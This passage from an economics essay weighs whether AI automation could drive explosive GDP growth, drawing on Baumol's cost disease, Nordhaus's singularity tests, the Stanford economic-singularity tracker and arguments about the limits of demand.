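In the 1960s the economists William Baumol and William Bowen studied the costs of the performing arts. Performing a string quartet takes as many players and as much time as it did two centuries ago. But musicians' pay has to rise roughly in line with pay elsewhere, or musicians will find other jobs, so concerts become more expensive relative to factory goods. This effect is known as Baumol's cost disease. If people keep buying such services as they become more expensive, a growing share of spending goes to the parts of the economy where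 productivity grows slowly.

*If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* (Harford 2025) describes how this happened first to farming and later to manufacturing and computing. Farming is now such a small share of GDP that doubling its productivity again would barely show up in the statistics. American manufacturing has fallen from more than a quarter of GDP in the early 1950s to about a tenth, although factories make several times as much as they did then. Part of that decline is due to imports rather than cost disease.

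Computing is a closer precedent for very fast growth. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, calculates that the cost of a standard computation fell by 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. The computing power a dollar could buy doubled about every 11 months, slightly faster than output in Binder's main estimate. But Jones shows that computing's share of the US economy has stayed at roughly 3 to 4.5% since 1985, because the price of computing fell almost as fast as the quantity grew.

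How much this added to GDP depends on what counts as a unit of computing. According to Conversable Economist's *Is GDP failing to capture AI* (2026), the official price of a computer of given quality fell by three-quarters between 2005 and 2018, or about 10% a year. If computing is 4% of the economy, growth at that pace adds about 0.4 percentage points a year to GDP growth. If statisticians instead treated every calculation as a unit of output, Nordhaus's figure would add about three points, more than the usual growth rate of the whole US economy. The lower figure is more sensible because doubling a computer's speed doesn't make it twice as useful.

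Across the whole economy, cost disease has been mild. Nordhaus compared prices and spending for 89 categories of American consumption from 1929 to 2012. Categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which slowed consumption growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. This suggests the elasticity of one half in the first example may be too low. At an elasticity of 0.9, goods would still take 40% of spending after five years, and output would be growing by 33% a year. But narrow categories of consumption can often replace one another more easily than manufactured goods can replace human care, so Nordhaus's result probably understates how much growth would slow in a boom limited to goods.

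### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Nordhaus defines an economic singularity as the point at which growth passes 20% a year. He thinks the surest route is for computers and software to replace workers easily in production. He simulates an economy with a fixed workforce, an elasticity of substitution of 1.25 between capital and labour, and capital that improves by 10% a year. Growth rises slowly for decades, then becomes explosive after about 70 years. Meanwhile, capital's share of income rises towards 100%.

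Nordhaus looked for early signs of this pattern in American data. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, updated in July 2026, covers some of the same signs and several others. The table compares its ratings with Nordhaus's results.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus, data to about 2015 | Stanford, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Ambiguous | Not tracked |
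| Productivity growth is rising | No | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes | Strong evidence |
| Capital is growing ever faster than output | No | Not tracked |
| Computers and software are a rising share of capital | Yes | Mild to strong evidence |
| Official figures miss rapid productivity growth | No | Not tracked |

Even the two positive results put the singularity a long way off. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% when capital receives about 80% of income. At the pace he measured, capital's share would not reach that level until about 2100.

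Stanford's researchers see "no decisive evidence" of a transformation in their 12 indicators. The two with strong evidence are capital's share of income and the share of business assets made up of software and research. But the researchers compare recent data with each trend's level in 2010, so an indicator that has simply kept rising at its old pace can count as strong evidence.

One of Stanford's additions is an estimate of how much of each dollar spent on electronics becomes income for the owners of capital rather than for workers, counting every supplier along the way. This comes close to measuring what Binder's calculation assumes. The share would be 100% if machines could make electronics without any human help, but it has been flat or falling slightly.

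Productivity growth may have started to rise. Fortune (2026) reports an estimate by Erik Brynjolfsson, the lab's director, that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its average over the previous decade. But the lab's tracker still shows no break from recent levels.

These tests are better at showing that a boom has begun than at predicting one. Extending past trends to 2100 assumes that automation continues at its old pace, which is the point in dispute. The test based on the capital-output ratio could be misleading, and Stanford's researchers dropped it because the ratio might rise while companies built up equipment, then fall as each machine began to produce more.

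### How much of the disagreement is about measurement?

Differences in measurement explain only a small part of the gap between the fast and slow forecasts at the start of a boom, but could explain most of it later. If machine output grew at Binder's main rate of about 80% a year, first-year GDP growth would be 36% in the consuming economy and 48% in the building economy. Jones and Tonetti forecast 2.5% growth by 2075 if automation continues at its historical pace, which is less than a tenth of either figure.

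By the fifth year, GDP growth in the consuming economy would have fallen to 6%. Someone looking only at GDP might think Jones and Tonetti were nearly right, even though machines would be making 19 times as much as at the start.

The slow forecasts cannot apply to the start of such a boom. For GDP to grow by only 2.5% while machine-made output doubled every year, that output would have to be less than 4% of spending, but goods and buildings now account for more than a third of US GDP. Economists who expect GDP growth to stay near its present rate must therefore expect physical output to grow slowly, at least until several doublings have made goods very cheap. The remaining disagreement is mainly about how soon machines can do the essential work.

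A smaller disagreement remains about what happens after full automation. Trammell expects machines to copy themselves extremely fast eventually, but he sees about a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply will permanently hold GDP back before its growth rate has risen tenfold. Overall, he thinks there is about an even chance that GDP growth never exceeds roughly 20 to 30% a year, ten times the present rate. These estimates are tentative and depend on what people will want when they are thousands of times richer.

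The boom could do people a lot of good even if GDP grew slowly. *AI will not supercharge GDP growth*, an opinion column in Gulf Times, gives the example of a drug that provides everyone with a hundred years of perfect health but adds almost nothing to GDP because it costs almost nothing to make. *GDP-B* (Collis, Diewert and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding the value people place on new and free products, estimated through experiments on how much people would have to be paid to give them up. Trammell thinks such surveys could in principle solve the problem of free products, but they would not remove path dependence.

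### Would anyone want so many goods?

A common objection to the idea of explosive growth is that people would soon have all the goods they could use. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes expected that within a century people's main problem would be filling their leisure time. Nordhaus sees no sign that people have run out of things to want.

World output is about $110 trillion a year, according to Coefficient Giving. The next table shows how much it would have to grow to give all 8.2 billion people an income that some people already have.

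| Income for everyone, per year | World output needed | Compared with today | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90,000, about US output per person | $740 trillion | 7 times | 2.7 |
| $250,000 | $2,050 trillion | 19 times | 4.2 |
| $1 million | $8,200 trillion | 75 times | 6.2 |

These figures use market exchange rates, which undervalue what poor countries produce. Adjusting for lower prices there would remove about one doubling from each row. Rich people also spend much of their money on services, status and scarce land, so physical output would not need to grow as much as total spending. Even so, consumers could absorb several doublings before everyone lived as the rich do now. At Binder's rate with consumption, a doubling every 2.2 years, six doublings would take about 13 years.

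People can want goods they can't afford. According to Coefficient Giving, the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China have an average income of $4,200 a year. If machines did all the work and a few people owned the machines, most of the world might be unable to buy what the machines made.

*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) describes a version of this problem in rich countries. When income shifts from workers to owners of capital, who spend less of each extra dollar, consumer demand can shrink even as output rises. The paper calls the gap between the growth of output and the growth of wages "Ghost GDP". But workers can still gain when this gap is large. If output grew by 50% and wages by 10%, workers could buy more than before. The paper also acknowledges that the problem is smaller when competition makes firms pass lower costs on to shoppers.

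Owners can put the income they don't spend on themselves into more machines, as they do in Binder's fastest-growing economy. Companies already invest on a large scale ahead of demand. The five biggest builders of data centres spent about $380 billion on new capital in 2025, and Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* reports an estimate of $1.09 trillion for 2027, about 19% of all private fixed investment in the US. But private investors build factories because they expect someone to buy the products eventually. If they came to doubt that, investment could collapse long before everyone's needs were met.

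A country's need for weapons depends on how many its rivals have, so military demand has no natural limit. The world now spends about 2.5% of its output on its armed forces, while the United States spent about 40% of its output on the war in 1944. Two rival countries that each feared falling behind could keep expanding their industries even if their citizens didn't want to consume any more.
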